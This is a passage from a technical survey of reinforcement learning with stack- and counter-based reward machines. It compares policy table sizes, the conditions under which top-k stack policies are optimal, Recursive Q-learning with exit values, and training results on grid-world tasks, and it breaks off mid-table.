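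A base-5 code that reserves the digit 0 for a blank has gaps, because no path's code contains a 0. Its codes for 20 moves go up to about 95 trillion. The gaps don't matter if the program stores only the rows that occur, but a program that sets aside a row for every counter value up to the maximum would need about 65 times as many.

The proof also includes the claim that the counting machine can have the same states and transitions as the stack machine. This can't be right in general, because multiplying and dividing take extra states. The extra states don't change the size of the policy table, because the policy acts only after the silent moves have finished.

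The table below shows how many cases each kind of policy distinguishes.

| What the policy sees | *n* = 10 | *n* = 20 | *n* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top symbol, four directions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| one counter, no silent moves | 11 | 21 | 41 |
| two counters, no silent moves | 121 | 441 | 1,681 |
| whole stack, four directions | about 1.4 million | about 1.5 trillion | about 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| counters that code this stack | about 1.4 million | about 1.5 trillion | about 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

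The two rows for counters without silent moves apply to simpler tasks, such as the letter task and the office errand.

### What the reward requires and what the machine adds

A policy table can be large because the reward depends on many details of the past, or because the machine stores details that don't matter. One can separate the two causes by comparing the number of configurations the machine can reach with the number of classes of distinguishable histories.

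Distinguishable histories must lead to different configurations, so a machine needs at least as many configurations as there are classes among histories of up to *n* events. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* proves this for any deterministic machine, even one with infinitely many states, so the minimum is the same whether the machine uses a stack, counters or another design.

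A deterministic machine also can't reach more configurations than there are histories, because each history ends in a single configuration. Suppose the maze machine pushes every direction twice. Then *m* = 2, and the formula for full-stack policies gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ stacks for 20 steps. But there are only about 1.5 trillion sequences of directions, and each one produces one stack.

In the coffee errand, the minimum is three cases, one for each class of the reward. The maximum is 5,230,176,601, the number of histories of up to 20 events with three possible events per step. A machine could give the right rewards but needlessly push every event onto a stack, and a policy that reads the full stack would then have billions of cases to learn instead of three.

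If the maze machine has to work for paths of every length, almost nothing it stores is redundant. It stores one stack for each path towards the treasure, and each path is its own class, so no other machine could merge any of them.

Counters can also match the minimum exactly. For example, the two-counter machine that checks for equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s tracks the lead of *a* over *b* and of *a* over *c*. Each lead lies between −*n* and *n*, and *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* gives the number of reachable pairs as (2*n* + 1)², or 1,681 for *n* = 20.

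That figure is too high, because many of these pairs can't occur. For example, a string of 20 letters can't have 20 more *a*s than *b*s and 20 fewer *a*s than *c*s. A pair depends only on what is left after removing as many complete sets of one *a*, one *b* and one *c* as possible. For each remaining length *s* of at least 1, there are 3*s* remainders, so the total is 1 + 3*n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 631 pairs for *n* = 20. Any two of them are distinguishable, so the reward requires all 631. A table with a row for every pair in the range would have 1,050 more rows, none of which would ever be used.

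The minimum applies to the machine's configurations, and therefore to any policy that sees the whole configuration, but not to one that sees only part of it. The machine must distinguish two histories if they can lead to different rewards, but the best action may be the same after both.

### An exponential lower bound

The fourth result is a lower bound for counting machines. Varricchione and colleagues prove that any counting machine for the task of marked palindromes of 0s and 1s, such as 011*x*110, where *x* is the mark, has a blow-up of at least order 2^*n*.

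The proof is that any two different strings of *n* letters are distinguishable. Appending *x* and then the reverse of the first string produces a marked palindrome from the first string but not from the second.

For example, the strings 011 and 010 must lead to different configurations, because 011*x*110 is a marked palindrome and 010*x*110 is not.

There are 2^*n* strings of *n* letters, so the machine needs at least 2^*n* configurations. If it has a fixed number of states |*U*|, it needs at least 2^*n*/|*U*| combinations of counter values, which is of order 2^*n*.

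Fischer and colleagues applied this argument only to the first half of a palindrome. Varricchione and colleagues extend it to all *n* letters of an episode, because the mark may still not have appeared after *n* letters and the machine must be able to process it if it comes.

This proof works for any deterministic machine, including one with a stack instead of counters. A full-stack policy for marked palindromes distinguishes up to 2^(*n* + 1) − 1 stacks, which is also of order 2^*n*. The theorem therefore shows that the table grows exponentially for every policy that takes the whole memory as input, not that counters are worse than a stack.

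It also concerns only counting machines that make silent moves, since the others can't recognise marked palindromes of every length.

### When the machine only has to be right for *n* steps

The lower bound of 2^*n* assumes one fixed machine that is correct for strings of every length. Two strings of *n* letters produce different rewards only after the mark and *n* more letters, a total of 2*n* + 1, so an episode of *n* steps ends before the rewards differ.

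Suppose instead that the machine only has to be right within the episode, and let *n* = 21. If the agent has produced 11 letters without a mark, the shortest possible marked palindrome has 11 + 1 + 11 = 23 letters, so the agent can't complete one in time. All such histories can share one configuration. Before the mark, the machine has to distinguish only the 2,047 strings of up to ten letters, compared with the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 strings in the original argument. In general, the lower bound falls from order 2^*n* to order 2^(*n*/2), which is still exponential.

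The same applies to the maze, where only stacks of height up to ten can still lead to the reward in a 20-step episode. There are 1,398,101 of these, or about one in a million of the stacks the fixed machine can build.

It isn't easy to make the stack machine ignore the taller stacks, because it reads only the top symbol, not the height. It could track the height in its states, with a separate version of "outward" for each height from zero to ten and one more for anything higher.

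A simpler option is to change only the policy table. While the agent is on its way out, all stacks taller than ten can share one row per grid cell, because the reward is out of reach and the agent only has to avoid making a wrong move after reaching the treasure. Sharing rows loses nothing if the agent can always stay away from the treasure. It cuts the table for the 25-cell grid from 73 trillion rows to about 70 million, which take up about 2.2 gigabytes.

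Such a table fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but it is slow to fill. Each ten-move path ends in a different stack, and the agent can follow only one path per episode. If walls blocked none of these paths, trying each one once would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes.

For other tasks, a limit on episode length makes a much bigger difference. When a string has to repeat its first log *n* letters after a marker, as in *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages*, the limit reduces exponential growth to linear. Replacing the logarithm with a slower-growing function can make the gap arbitrarily large. For these tasks, a designer who knows the episode length is better off writing a finite reward machine, although a single stack or counting machine that works for every length may look more elegant.

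### Giving both policies the same view

Varricchione and colleagues say in their conclusion that a top-1 policy can be exponentially smaller than a policy for a counting machine on the same task. For the maze with 20 steps, the top-1 policy has 5 cases and the counter policy has about 1.5 trillion. The claim is correct for the two methods as published, because Bester and colleagues give their policy the actual counter values. But the counter policy receives all of its machine's memory, while the stack policy receives only part. If both policies receive everything, their tables grow at the same exponential rate.

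The rules of a counting machine use only one fact about each counter, whether it is zero. A designer could also restrict the policy's view to this fact instead of showing it the counter values. With *j* counters, the policy would then distinguish 2^*j* cases, however long the episode lasts.

For a task that needs one counter, the zero-test gives the same information as the top of the stack, because in the translation by Varricchione and colleagues the top symbol shows only whether the counter is at zero. In the letter task, a top-1 policy and a counter policy based only on the zero-test therefore each distinguish two cases. A policy based on the whole stack or the counter's value would distinguish up to 21 cases in 20 steps.

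In the maze, the agent needs to know the top symbol of the stack to choose its way back. Zero-tests alone are not enough, because they reveal only whether the coded stack is empty. But the counting machine must also compute the top symbol to check the agent's next move, and it does so by dividing the code and taking the remainder.

The machine can keep that remainder in its state. Fischer and colleagues do this when they use counters to simulate a Turing machine. They store the current tape symbol in the machine's finite memory and code only the rest of the tape as numbers. For the maze, the state would hold the top direction, and the counter would hold the code for everything below it. In base 4, with the digits 1 to 4, the machine works as follows.

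| Agent's path so far | Direction in the state | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0 |
| up, up | up | 1 |
| up, up, left | left | 5 |
| up, up, left, up | up | 23 |

To record the last "up", the machine multiplies its counter, 5, by 4, adds 3 for the old top symbol "left" to get 23, and puts "up" in its state. To undo this move, it divides 23 by 4. The quotient, 5, goes back into the counter, and the remainder, 3, puts "left" back in the state.

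A policy that depends on this machine's state but not its counters distinguishes the same five cases as a top-1 policy, and also whether the agent is on its way out or back. On the 25-cell grid, its table has 250 rows, as many as the top-1 table. A designer can imitate any top-*k* policy in the same way, by keeping the top *k* symbols in the machine's state.

The exponential saving therefore comes from hiding most of the memory from the policy, which is possible with either counters or a stack. A stack makes this easier because its top symbols are directly readable, while a designer who uses counters has to build the code and the arithmetic into the machine. The stack machine is also much faster in the maze because it doesn't need trillions of silent moves. These are good reasons to use a stack for retracing a path, but they don't affect the size of the policy table.

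### Tasks with slower growth

Many tasks that need a stack or a counter don't lead to exponential growth. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of *N* 0s followed by *N* 1s. A stack machine pushes the same symbol for every 0 and pops one for every 1, so its stacks differ only in height and there are at most *n* + 1 of them. A single counter takes at most *n* + 1 values for the same reason. Both policies therefore grow linearly, with up to 21 cases each when *n* = 20.

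The general formula for full-stack policies doesn't give this linear result when applied literally. The machine needs one symbol to count with and another to mark the bottom of the stack, so |Γ| = 2, and the formula gives 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 stacks. The linear result comes from counting only the stacks the machine can build. The formula for a one-symbol alphabet gives the right number only if one leaves out the marker.

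Other tasks fall between linear and exponential growth. Suppose the maze is a corridor with one corner, so the agent always goes right some number of times, then up some number of times until it finds the treasure. Both numbers vary between episodes and have no upper limit. Every stack on the way out then has some number of "up" symbols on top of some number of "right" symbols. For *n* = 20, there are 21 × 22/2 = 231 such stacks.

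Two counters, one for each part of the corridor, can do the same job without silent moves, and they also take on 231 combinations of values. Both counts grow quadratically with *n*. The agent still has to return by the same path, but it has fewer paths to choose from, so the machine has fewer to store.

Because growth varies this much between tasks, Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between a stack and counters case by case. They add that if a top-*k* policy is enough for optimal behaviour, a designer who wants a small table should prefer it to a full-stack policy. The same reasoning applies to a counter policy that is given only the machine's state or the zero-tests.

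## How much of the stack a policy needs to see

A policy that ignores most of the stack needs only a small table, but it may choose worse actions. A policy needs to see a symbol only if that symbol changes which action is best now.

### What the best action depends on

In the letter task, the agent should keep visiting the A cell until B appears, whatever the count. After B, it should go to the C cell and step off and back on until the task ends, however many Cs remain. The machine uses the count to determine when to give the reward, but the policy can be the same for every count.

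In the maze, the policy needs to see only the top symbol of the stack. Suppose the machine records only moves that succeed, and gives the reward only when the stack is empty. On the way out, the shortest route to the treasure is best whatever the stack holds, because each step saved also saves one on the way back. On the way back, the agent has to make the opposite of the move on top of the stack, because any other move ends the task with a penalty.

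Both assumptions matter. If the machine instead gives the reward as soon as the returning agent reaches the start, the best route to the treasure can depend on the whole path so far. For example, an agent that has wandered for 50 steps and is now next to the start should step onto the start before going to the treasure, because its return trip will then end there.

Varricchione and colleagues describe a cleaning task where the policy needs to see the whole stack. The stack holds a list of rooms to clean, and each room needs different supplies from a storage room. Suppose three rooms lie 10, 11 and 12 steps along a corridor from the storage room, where the agent starts. If it collects all the supplies first, it reaches the last room after 12 steps. A policy that sees only the next room on the list makes a separate trip for each room, which takes 10 + 10 + 11 + 11 + 12 = 54 steps.

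This example assumes that picking up supplies takes time or that the agent can carry only a few of them. If the agent could pick up everything in the storage room at once and carry it all, it could do so every time without looking at the list.

### When a top-*k* policy loses nothing

A top-*k* policy can't distinguish two situations if the environment state, the machine state and the top *k* symbols are the same in both. Such situations form a group, and the policy must act the same way throughout the group. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best top-*k* policies do as well as the best full-stack policies if two things are true within every group:

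- All situations have the same optimal value.
- All situations have the same set of optimal actions.

The maze fails this test for *k* = 1. Suppose the agent reaches the treasure either by "up, up, left, up" or by "right, up, left, up, left, up". Both paths end in the same cell with "up" on top of the stack, so they belong to the same group. With γ = 0.9, the way back is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 after the first path but 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 after the second, although the best action is "down" in both cases.

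Varricchione and colleagues say their approach shows that top-1 policies are as good as full-stack policies in the maze. This conclusion is right under the two assumptions above, but their condition doesn't establish it. The condition would come closer to establishing it with γ = 1, which the earlier version of their paper allowed, because every configuration the agent can reach would then be worth exactly 1.

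The letter task fails the other half of the test for *k* = 0, where the policy sees no symbols. Every action is optimal when no Cs remain, because any action then completes the task, but only moves that lead to the next C are optimal when some remain. The sets of optimal actions therefore differ, yet a policy that always heads for the next C is optimal in both cases.

A weaker condition is enough: each group must have at least one action that is optimal in every situation the agent can reach in that group. To see why, let *v*\* be the optimal values, and let π be the top-*k* policy that picks the shared action in each group. The action is optimal, so in every situation *x*

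*v*\*(*x*) = expected value of *r* + γ*v*\*(*x′*) when the agent follows π

The values *v*^π that the agent earns by following π satisfy the same equation. The contraction argument for the Bellman operator also applies to a fixed policy, so the equation has only one bounded solution, and π is therefore optimal.

The condition is also necessary for a policy to be optimal in every situation. Such a policy takes only optimal actions, and its action probabilities are the same throughout a group, so any action it takes in a group must be optimal in every situation in that group.

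A policy needs to see less of the stack if only the value from the start of the episode matters. In a fixed maze, an agent can always follow the same shortest path, which never visits a cell twice. On the way back, it can then choose each move from its position alone, so even a policy that sees no stack symbols can earn the maximum. The agent needs the top symbol when it leaves this path, as it does whenever it explores during training.

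### Checking the condition

Both conditions refer to optimal values or actions in the full product process. To check them by computation, a designer has to solve that process first, which a top-*k* policy was meant to avoid. Varricchione and colleagues add that the check is impossible in practice for an infinite process, and suggest limiting the stack's height according to the episode length. Even for the 25-cell maze, this leaves trillions of rows.

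One way to spread the work is to solve small examples and reuse the result in larger ones. Walsh, Li and Littman propose this in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* for processes whose states consist of several variables. Their method solves a sample of small processes, finds which variables matter in each, and keeps any variable that matters in at least one. They admit that the first stage can be very slow, and that a small sample may miss a variable that matters elsewhere.

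A general argument, where one exists, is a better check than a computation. For a stack, the argument about shortest routes and opposite moves takes a few sentences and covers mazes of every size. Solving a few small mazes would show only for those mazes that the best action depends on the top symbol alone.

### What hidden symbols can cost

If the condition fails, the loss can be large. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action earns *R* and moves to the other state, while the other action earns −*R* and leaves the state unchanged. The action that earns *R* differs between the two states.

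With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. An agent that can't tell them apart and always chooses the same action earns at most 1 on its first step and −1 on every later step, for a total of at most −8. Choosing at random gives an expected total of 0. Raising *R* makes these differences arbitrarily large. A tall stack that alternates between two kinds of job causes the same problem for a policy that can't see which kind is on top.

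The example also shows that a policy with a limited view may need to choose at random, which is never necessary when the agent sees the full state.

Discounting limits the damage from symbols deep in the stack. Suppose that the machine pops at most one symbol per environment step and that no reward is larger than *B* in size. If two stacks share their top *k* symbols, the same actions and outcomes earn the same rewards for the first *k* steps. The optimal values of the two stacks can therefore differ by at most

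δ = 2*B*γ^*k*/(1 − γ)

Now let a top-*k* policy pick, for each group, an action that is optimal for one of the group's stacks. For any other stack in the group, this action is at most 2δ worse than the best one. Adding up these losses over all later steps, with discounting, gives a total loss of at most

2δ/(1 − γ) = 4*B*γ^*k*/(1 − γ)²

This bound doesn't depend on episode length, so for any discount factor below 1, some fixed *k* keeps the loss small for episodes of every length. That *k* may be far too large to use. With *B* = 1 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes *k* = 79, and with four symbols the policy would have to distinguish about 5 × 10⁴⁷ cases. With γ = 0.5, *k* = 8 is enough, with 87,381 cases. These are worst-case figures, and *k* = 1 is enough for the maze at any discount factor.

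### The PaintWorld experiment

The earlier version of the pushdown paper includes an experiment designed to show how a limited view of the stack hurts a policy. In PaintWorld, the agent has to request soap to clean up paint. At the start of each episode, the machine pushes one symbol for each stain, and the number of stains is random, from one to five. The agent can request one to five units of soap at a time, and a request for *i* units carries a penalty of *i*/(*i* + 1).

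One large request incurs a smaller total penalty than several small ones. The penalty for five units is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 in one request, but 2.5 in five requests. Requesting more than needed is also wasteful, since a single stain needs only one unit, with a penalty of 0.5. The agent should therefore request exactly as many units as there are stains.

Varricchione and colleagues trained five agents for 500 episodes of at most five steps each. The first agent saw only the top symbol, the second saw the top two, and so on up to five. After every five training episodes, they tested each agent once with each number of stains. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the agent that saw all five learned to make the right request every time.

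If each unit of soap removes one stain, the best possible results are easy to calculate. An agent that sees *k* symbols knows the exact number of stains when there are fewer than *k*. Otherwise, it does best to request five units, since a second request would reduce the reward more than the extra soap would.

| Symbols the agent sees | Best request when it sees that many stains | Lowest average cost |
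|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.710 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few symbols. The second symbol lowers the average cost by almost 0.07, while the fifth lowers it by less than 0.01.

PaintWorld is an unusual use of a reward machine, because the machine always outputs a reward of 0 and all the penalties come from the agent's requests. The stack mainly lets the agent see the number of stains, which it couldn't see otherwise. With at most five stains, a finite machine could do the same.

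### Learning with part of the stack hidden

Even if an optimal top-*k* policy exists, Q-learning may not find it. The agent sees only part of the stack, and what it sees doesn't determine what happens next. In the maze, for example, a correct move reveals the next symbol on the stack, and a top-1 policy has no information about that symbol beforehand. The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't cover learning under partial observation.

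A delivery task shows how this can go wrong. The agent first accepts an order for either one parcel or five, and the large order pays a bonus of 0.1. Each delivery then takes one step, and the machine gives a reward of 1 when the stack is empty. With γ = 0.9, the small order is worth 0.9 at the start, and the large one is worth 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.69. The best policy accepts the small order and delivers the parcel, and it only needs to see the top symbol.

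With a top-1 table, both orders lead to the same row, "parcel on top". Let *w* be the estimated value of that row. The estimate for the small order moves towards 0.9*w*, and the estimate for the large order moves towards 0.1 + 0.9*w*. The large order looks better by 0.1 whatever *w* is, so the agent learns to accept it, and more training doesn't help.

According to Walsh and colleagues, if merged states share an optimal action and its value, Q-learning ends up with an optimal policy, although its value estimates may keep changing unless the agent explores in a fixed way. They also note that if merged states share only an optimal action, Q-learning can settle on a worse policy. The pushdown paper's condition on values is therefore stricter than necessary for a good top-*k* policy to exist, but it helps ensure that Q-learning can find one.

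One example is a grid world with two coordinates and two irrelevant-looking variables, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both coordinates and the colour. The two coordinates are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and one coordinate is enough to preserve just the best action. But planning with only that coordinate in larger versions of the world produced a suboptimal policy.

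A stronger guarantee requires merged histories to have the same optimal value for every action, a condition that *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) calls state uniformity. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning then converges even if the next observation depends on the entire history. Stacks of different heights rarely meet this condition when γ is below 1, because a taller stack usually means a longer wait for the final reward.

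Without such agreement, the estimates depend on how the agent behaves during training. Singh and colleagues prove that if the agent explores in a fixed way, Q-learning converges to values that average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent meets them. An agent that wanders a lot in the maze builds taller stacks and so learns lower values for the way back. Counterfactual updates can also change the weights. If the agent makes one update for every observed stack, a stack seen once counts as much as one seen a thousand times.

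*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) cites a proof that Q-learning with a fixed window of recent observations converges, and that it comes close to the optimum if the hidden state meets a stability condition. Roughly, the condition requires that old observations gradually stop mattering. A stack can violate it because the first symbol pushed is the last to be popped and may decide the final reward.

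The maze partly avoids these problems. On the way back, a wrong move brings an immediate penalty of 1, while the right move never leads to a negative estimate if all estimates start at 0, so averaging over different stacks can't rank the wrong move above the right one. The way out has no such guarantee, because the estimate for reaching the treasure from a given side depends on how long the agent's earlier paths from that side were. Top-1 agents still learned the task.

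Other learning methods may do better than Q-learning in these cases. Walsh and colleagues suggest policy search, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. In the delivery task, this comparison would show that episodes with the small order earn more. However, *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy under partial observation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The same paper reports that methods that give more weight to total reward often work very well.

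### Replacing the stack with exit values

Hahn and colleagues summarise the whole stack instead of cutting it off at a fixed depth. Their model, a recursive Markov decision process, consists of a finite number of components, each a small decision process that can call itself or other components. A component has one or more exits, which work like a function's possible return values. A call adds an entry to the stack, and reaching an exit removes it.

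An exit value is the total reward the agent can expect after leaving the current component through a given exit. If two stacks lead to the same exit values, the same behaviour is optimal for both, so the policy can use the short list of exit values in place of the stack.

In the cleaning task, suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent is in the storage room to fetch a mop for the next room. It can leave with only the mop, or spend 2 more steps to also fetch bleach. If a later room needs bleach, an agent that leaves without it will have to make another trip of 20 steps, so the exit values might be −15 with bleach and −35 without. If no later room needs it, both might be −15. The agent should fetch the bleach only in the first case, and it can tell which case it is in from the exit values, without seeing the list of rooms.

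Formally, let **v** be the list of exit values and *x*(**v**, *q*) the best expected total reward from point *q* in a component. Hahn and colleagues define it with three rules:

- At an exit, *x*(**v**, *q*) is the value of that exit in **v**.
- At a call, *x*(**v**, *q*) = *x*(**v′**, *e*), where *e* is the entry of the called component. The new list **v′** contains the values, under **v**, of the points where that component can return.
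- Anywhere else, *x*(**v**, *q*) is the maximum over actions of the expected value of *r* + *x*(**v**, *q′*).

The process starts with all exit values at zero. Hahn and colleagues prove that any optimal policy under these rules is also optimal in the original process with the full stack. They assume that the process ends after a finite expected number of steps under every policy, so that total rewards are finite without discounting.

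Only differences between exit values affect the best action. The best action is the same for exit values of −15 and −35 as for −115 and −135, because the agent loses the extra 100 whichever exit it uses. Hahn and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest value from every value in the list, so both lists become 20 and 0.

If every component has only one exit, this leaves only a zero. An optimal policy then needs only the current point in the current component and can ignore the rest of the stack. This also helps explain why one symbol is enough in the maze. If each outward move is a call, the agent can return from it successfully only by making the opposite move, which brings it back to the cell it came from. The top symbol identifies the current call, and the symbols below it affect only how much longer the agent has to walk.

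Discounting at every step changes the single-exit result, because the best action can then depend on the rest of the stack even with only one exit. Suppose that a subtask offers a fast route, which takes one step and earns nothing, and a slow route, which takes three steps and earns 1 at the end. Without discounting, the slow route is always better by 1. With γ = 0.9, the better route depends on the exit value, which depends on the rest of the stack. The slow route is still better when the exit value is 0, at 0.81 against 0, but when the exit value is 10, the fast route is worth 9 and the slow one about 8.1.

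Hahn and colleagues handle such discounting by ending the whole process with a small probability at each step. This gives each component a second exit, so the single-exit result no longer applies. They also consider discounting once per call instead of once per step, which keeps a single exit.

An earlier paper, *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition* (2012), also uses exits to summarise a stack, in programs with nested subroutines. It calculates the value of what happens after a subroutine from the probabilities of leaving the subroutine in each state and the values at higher levels of the stack. These probabilities are often simple or known in advance, which makes them easier to learn than the values.

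### Recursive Q-learning

Hahn and colleagues turn these rules into a learning algorithm, Recursive Q-learning. Its table has an estimate for each combination of point, exit values and action. When the agent makes a call, the algorithm does the following:

1. Look up the current estimate for each point where the called component can return.
2. Subtract the smallest of these numbers from all of them to get the new exit values.
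3. Update the estimate for the call, adding back the number subtracted.
4. Put the old exit values on a stack and continue with the new ones.

At an exit, the algorithm uses that exit's value for the update and takes the previous list off the stack. The program still keeps a stack during each episode, but the policy uses only the current list.

Exit values can be any real numbers, so a table needs rounding to stay finite. In one experiment, the researchers rounded to the nearest 0.001. They also used neural networks, which can take unrounded values. The exit values are also estimates that change during training, so the same stack can lead to different rows of the table.

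Because of this difficulty, the convergence guarantee is weaker with several exits than with single exits. With single exits, the exit values are always zero after the subtraction, and Hahn and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning. With several exits, they prove convergence only if the environment is deterministic, the learning rate is 1 and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

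They tested the method on three tasks, with ten runs each:

- **Cloud computing.** The agent can run a job as a whole at a cost of 8, or split it into three parts. It can run each part on a fast server that costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4, or on a reliable one that costs 1.5 but may be interrupted. Recursive Q-learning quickly found the optimal policy, with an expected total of −5.3425, while ordinary Q-learning kept moving around a worse one.
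- **An infinitely deep cave.** The agent needs climbing equipment to get out, and the best route to it crosses traps that can drop the agent to a deeper level. Recursive Q-learning learned to take the risk, but ordinary Q-learning did not improve.
- **Palindromes.** On a grid of nine cells, the agent must reach the centre with a sequence of moves that forms a palindrome of even length. It earns 50 for success. A neural-network version of Recursive Q-learning learned an optimal policy, and a standard deep Q-network found no good one.

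The palindromes have no marked middle, so no deterministic stack machine can recognise them. Hahn and colleagues used a nondeterministic machine and gave the agent a special action for choosing between the machine's possible moves. The agent therefore decides when to start reversing its path.

In all three tasks, the ordinary learner treated calls and returns as normal moves. The results therefore show that using exit values is much better than ignoring the stack, but not how it compares with using a full-stack table or a top-*k* policy.

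### A question that no program can answer

Hahn and colleagues also prove that when the stack is unbounded, no algorithm can decide, for every recursive process and number *D*, whether some policy earns more than *D* on average.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are finite automata that move at random after each letter. No program can decide, for every such automaton, whether some word takes it to an accepting state with probability above 1/2. The proof turns this question into a decision problem for an agent. The agent first chooses a word by pushing one call per letter onto the stack, in reverse order, and then has no more choices. The process reads the letters and makes the automaton's random moves only as the calls return, so the agent must commit to the whole word before it sees any outcome.

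The printed proof has a gap. It ensures that the process ends by stopping it with a fixed probability at each letter, which counts as failure, but it leaves the required probability of success at 1/2. If the probability of stopping is 0.1 per letter, the process gets through a seven-letter word with probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so only words of up to six letters can reach 1/2, and a program could check them all.

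A small change repairs the proof. The agent earns 1 if the automaton accepts, −1 if it rejects, and 0 if the process stops early. The expected reward for a word with acceptance probability *p* is then (2*p* − 1) times the probability that the process does not stop early. This is above 0 exactly when *p* is above 1/2, however long the word is. With *D* = 0, the problem is again undecidable.

The same argument works for pushdown reward machines. The agent chooses letters, which the machine pushes, and then must repeat them in the order they come off the stack while the environment makes the automaton's random moves. A wrong letter ends the task with a penalty of −1. With discounting, continuing is never worse than taking this penalty immediately, so the agent has no reason to change the word it chose.

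If the task also has an opening move that ends it with a reward of 0, that move is optimal exactly when no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, so no program can always decide whether a given action is optimal. A general method for checking top-*k* policies therefore can't work by finding the optimal actions for stacks of unlimited height.

If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a program can still approximate the value of a situation to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. If one action is better than all the others, the program will eventually identify it, but it may never be able to confirm that two actions have exactly equal values.

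### Connecting the two approaches

Hahn and colleagues mention reward machines with a stack as an application of their method, and state that recursive processes can capture any context-free requirement on a finite environment. Varricchione and colleagues note that this claim has no formal argument behind it, and leave the exact connection to future research.

A direct translation would treat each push as a call and each pop as a return. After a pop, the agent could be in any environment state and the machine in any machine state, so a component might need an exit for every pair. A grid of 25 cells and a machine with two states would give 50 exits, each with its own value. A table indexed by those 50 values, even rounded, could be larger than one indexed by the full stack, although many of the exits would never occur in a task like the maze.

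A policy can also have its own memory, separate from the reward machine's. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (Movaghar, 2025) classifies policies by their memory, from none to a stack or an unlimited tape. An agent with its own memory could record only what it needs for its next decisions, such as the supplies still to collect, while the reward machine keeps the full list.

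## What the training experiments found

Between 2023 and 2025, three research groups trained agents on tasks designed for reward machines with extra memory. Most of the tasks are small grid worlds. The agents often differ in more than the size of their policy tables, so a failure doesn't always mean the table was too large.

### Counters against finite machines

Bester and colleagues made the first comparison in 2023, on a four-letter version of the letter task. The agent must observe A *N* times, then B, then C, then D *N* times. One agent learned with a counting machine, and the others with finite reward machines. All used counterfactual updates, and one finite-machine agent also used reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. The agent with the counting machine needed far fewer environment steps than the others to learn to solve the task, averaged over 40 independent trials.

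Much of this advantage came from using a separate finite machine for each value of *N*. The agent had to learn a new policy for each machine, which increased the total number of training steps. A single finite machine with 31 non-terminal states could have handled every *N* up to 10. An agent with that machine would have shared its experience across values of *N*, as the counting agent did.

Bester's 2024 thesis contains a fairer comparison, on the three-letter version of the task. *N* was equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and each of 100 runs lasted 100,000 steps. The measure was the agent's success rate during training. With counterfactual updates, the finite machine and the counting machine gave almost identical results, and both did much better than plain Q-learning. Bester and colleagues' proof that the two machines have matching configurations predicts the similarity of their results.

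The results for the office errand changed in the same way. In five trials in 2023, the agent with the counting machine learned much faster than the agents with finite machines. In the thesis, with one to three items of mail and 100 runs, the two kinds of machine again gave similar results. The later finding is more reliable because it comes from twenty times as many runs and agrees with the proof. These experiments give no good evidence that counters make learning faster.

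Counterfactual updates do speed up learning, and the thesis examines why using a deep Q-network. This method estimates *q*(*s*, *a*) with a neural network instead of a table and learns from random samples of stored past steps. As *N* rose from 1 to 7, a random agent became less likely to complete the letter task. Without counterfactual updates, the store therefore contained fewer rewards, and the number of steps the network needed to learn the task grew exponentially. With them, the amount of reward passing through the store stayed almost constant, and the number of steps grew much more slowly.

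The thesis also tests a hierarchical method, which trains many small policies, each for one change of configuration, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. In the office errand, this method learned fastest. In the letter task, it learned quickly at first but ended up with worse policies than the simpler methods. Each small policy learns to change the configuration as soon as possible, even if that leaves the agent badly placed for what comes next.

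### The letter task with a stack

In all of these experiments, the policy received the full counter values. The experiments that Varricchione and colleagues presented in Melbourne in November 2025 instead kept the machine the same and varied how much of its memory the policy received.

At regular intervals during training, Varricchione and colleagues ran ten test episodes. They plotted the median reward and the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, on a scale from −1 to 1. These ranges show how much rewards varied across test episodes. They are less informative about whether two agents with similar final rewards would rank in the same order if training were repeated.

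The first task was the three-letter task. Each time the agent observes A, the cell has a probability of 1/2 of changing to B for the rest of the episode. Half of all episodes therefore have a single A, and only one in 32 has more than five. Six agents took part:

- two with a counting machine, one using plain Q-learning and one using counterfactual updates
- two top-1 agents with a stack machine, one using each method
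- two full-stack agents with the same stack machine, one using each method

The top-1 agent with plain Q-learning learned about as fast as the counting agent with counterfactual updates, so hiding most of the stack helped about as much as the extra updates did. Varricchione and colleagues also report in the earlier version of the paper that the top-1 agent's results varied less.

The full-stack agent and the counting agent, both using plain Q-learning, improved only towards the end of training and did not catch up with the others. In this task, the stack's height and the counter's value give a policy the same information, so it makes sense that the two agents performed alike.

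The two stack agents with counterfactual updates learned fastest. It is less clear why the full-stack agent learned faster than the counting agent with counterfactual updates, since both can update the same configurations. A difference in settings or code is a more likely cause than the stack itself.

### The mazes

The same six agents then had to find a treasure and retrace their path in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. An episode ended when the agent reached a step limit or the computer reached a running-time limit.

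| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top-1, plain Q-learning | solved | solved | solved | |
| full stack, plain Q-learning | solved | failed | failed | size of the policy table |
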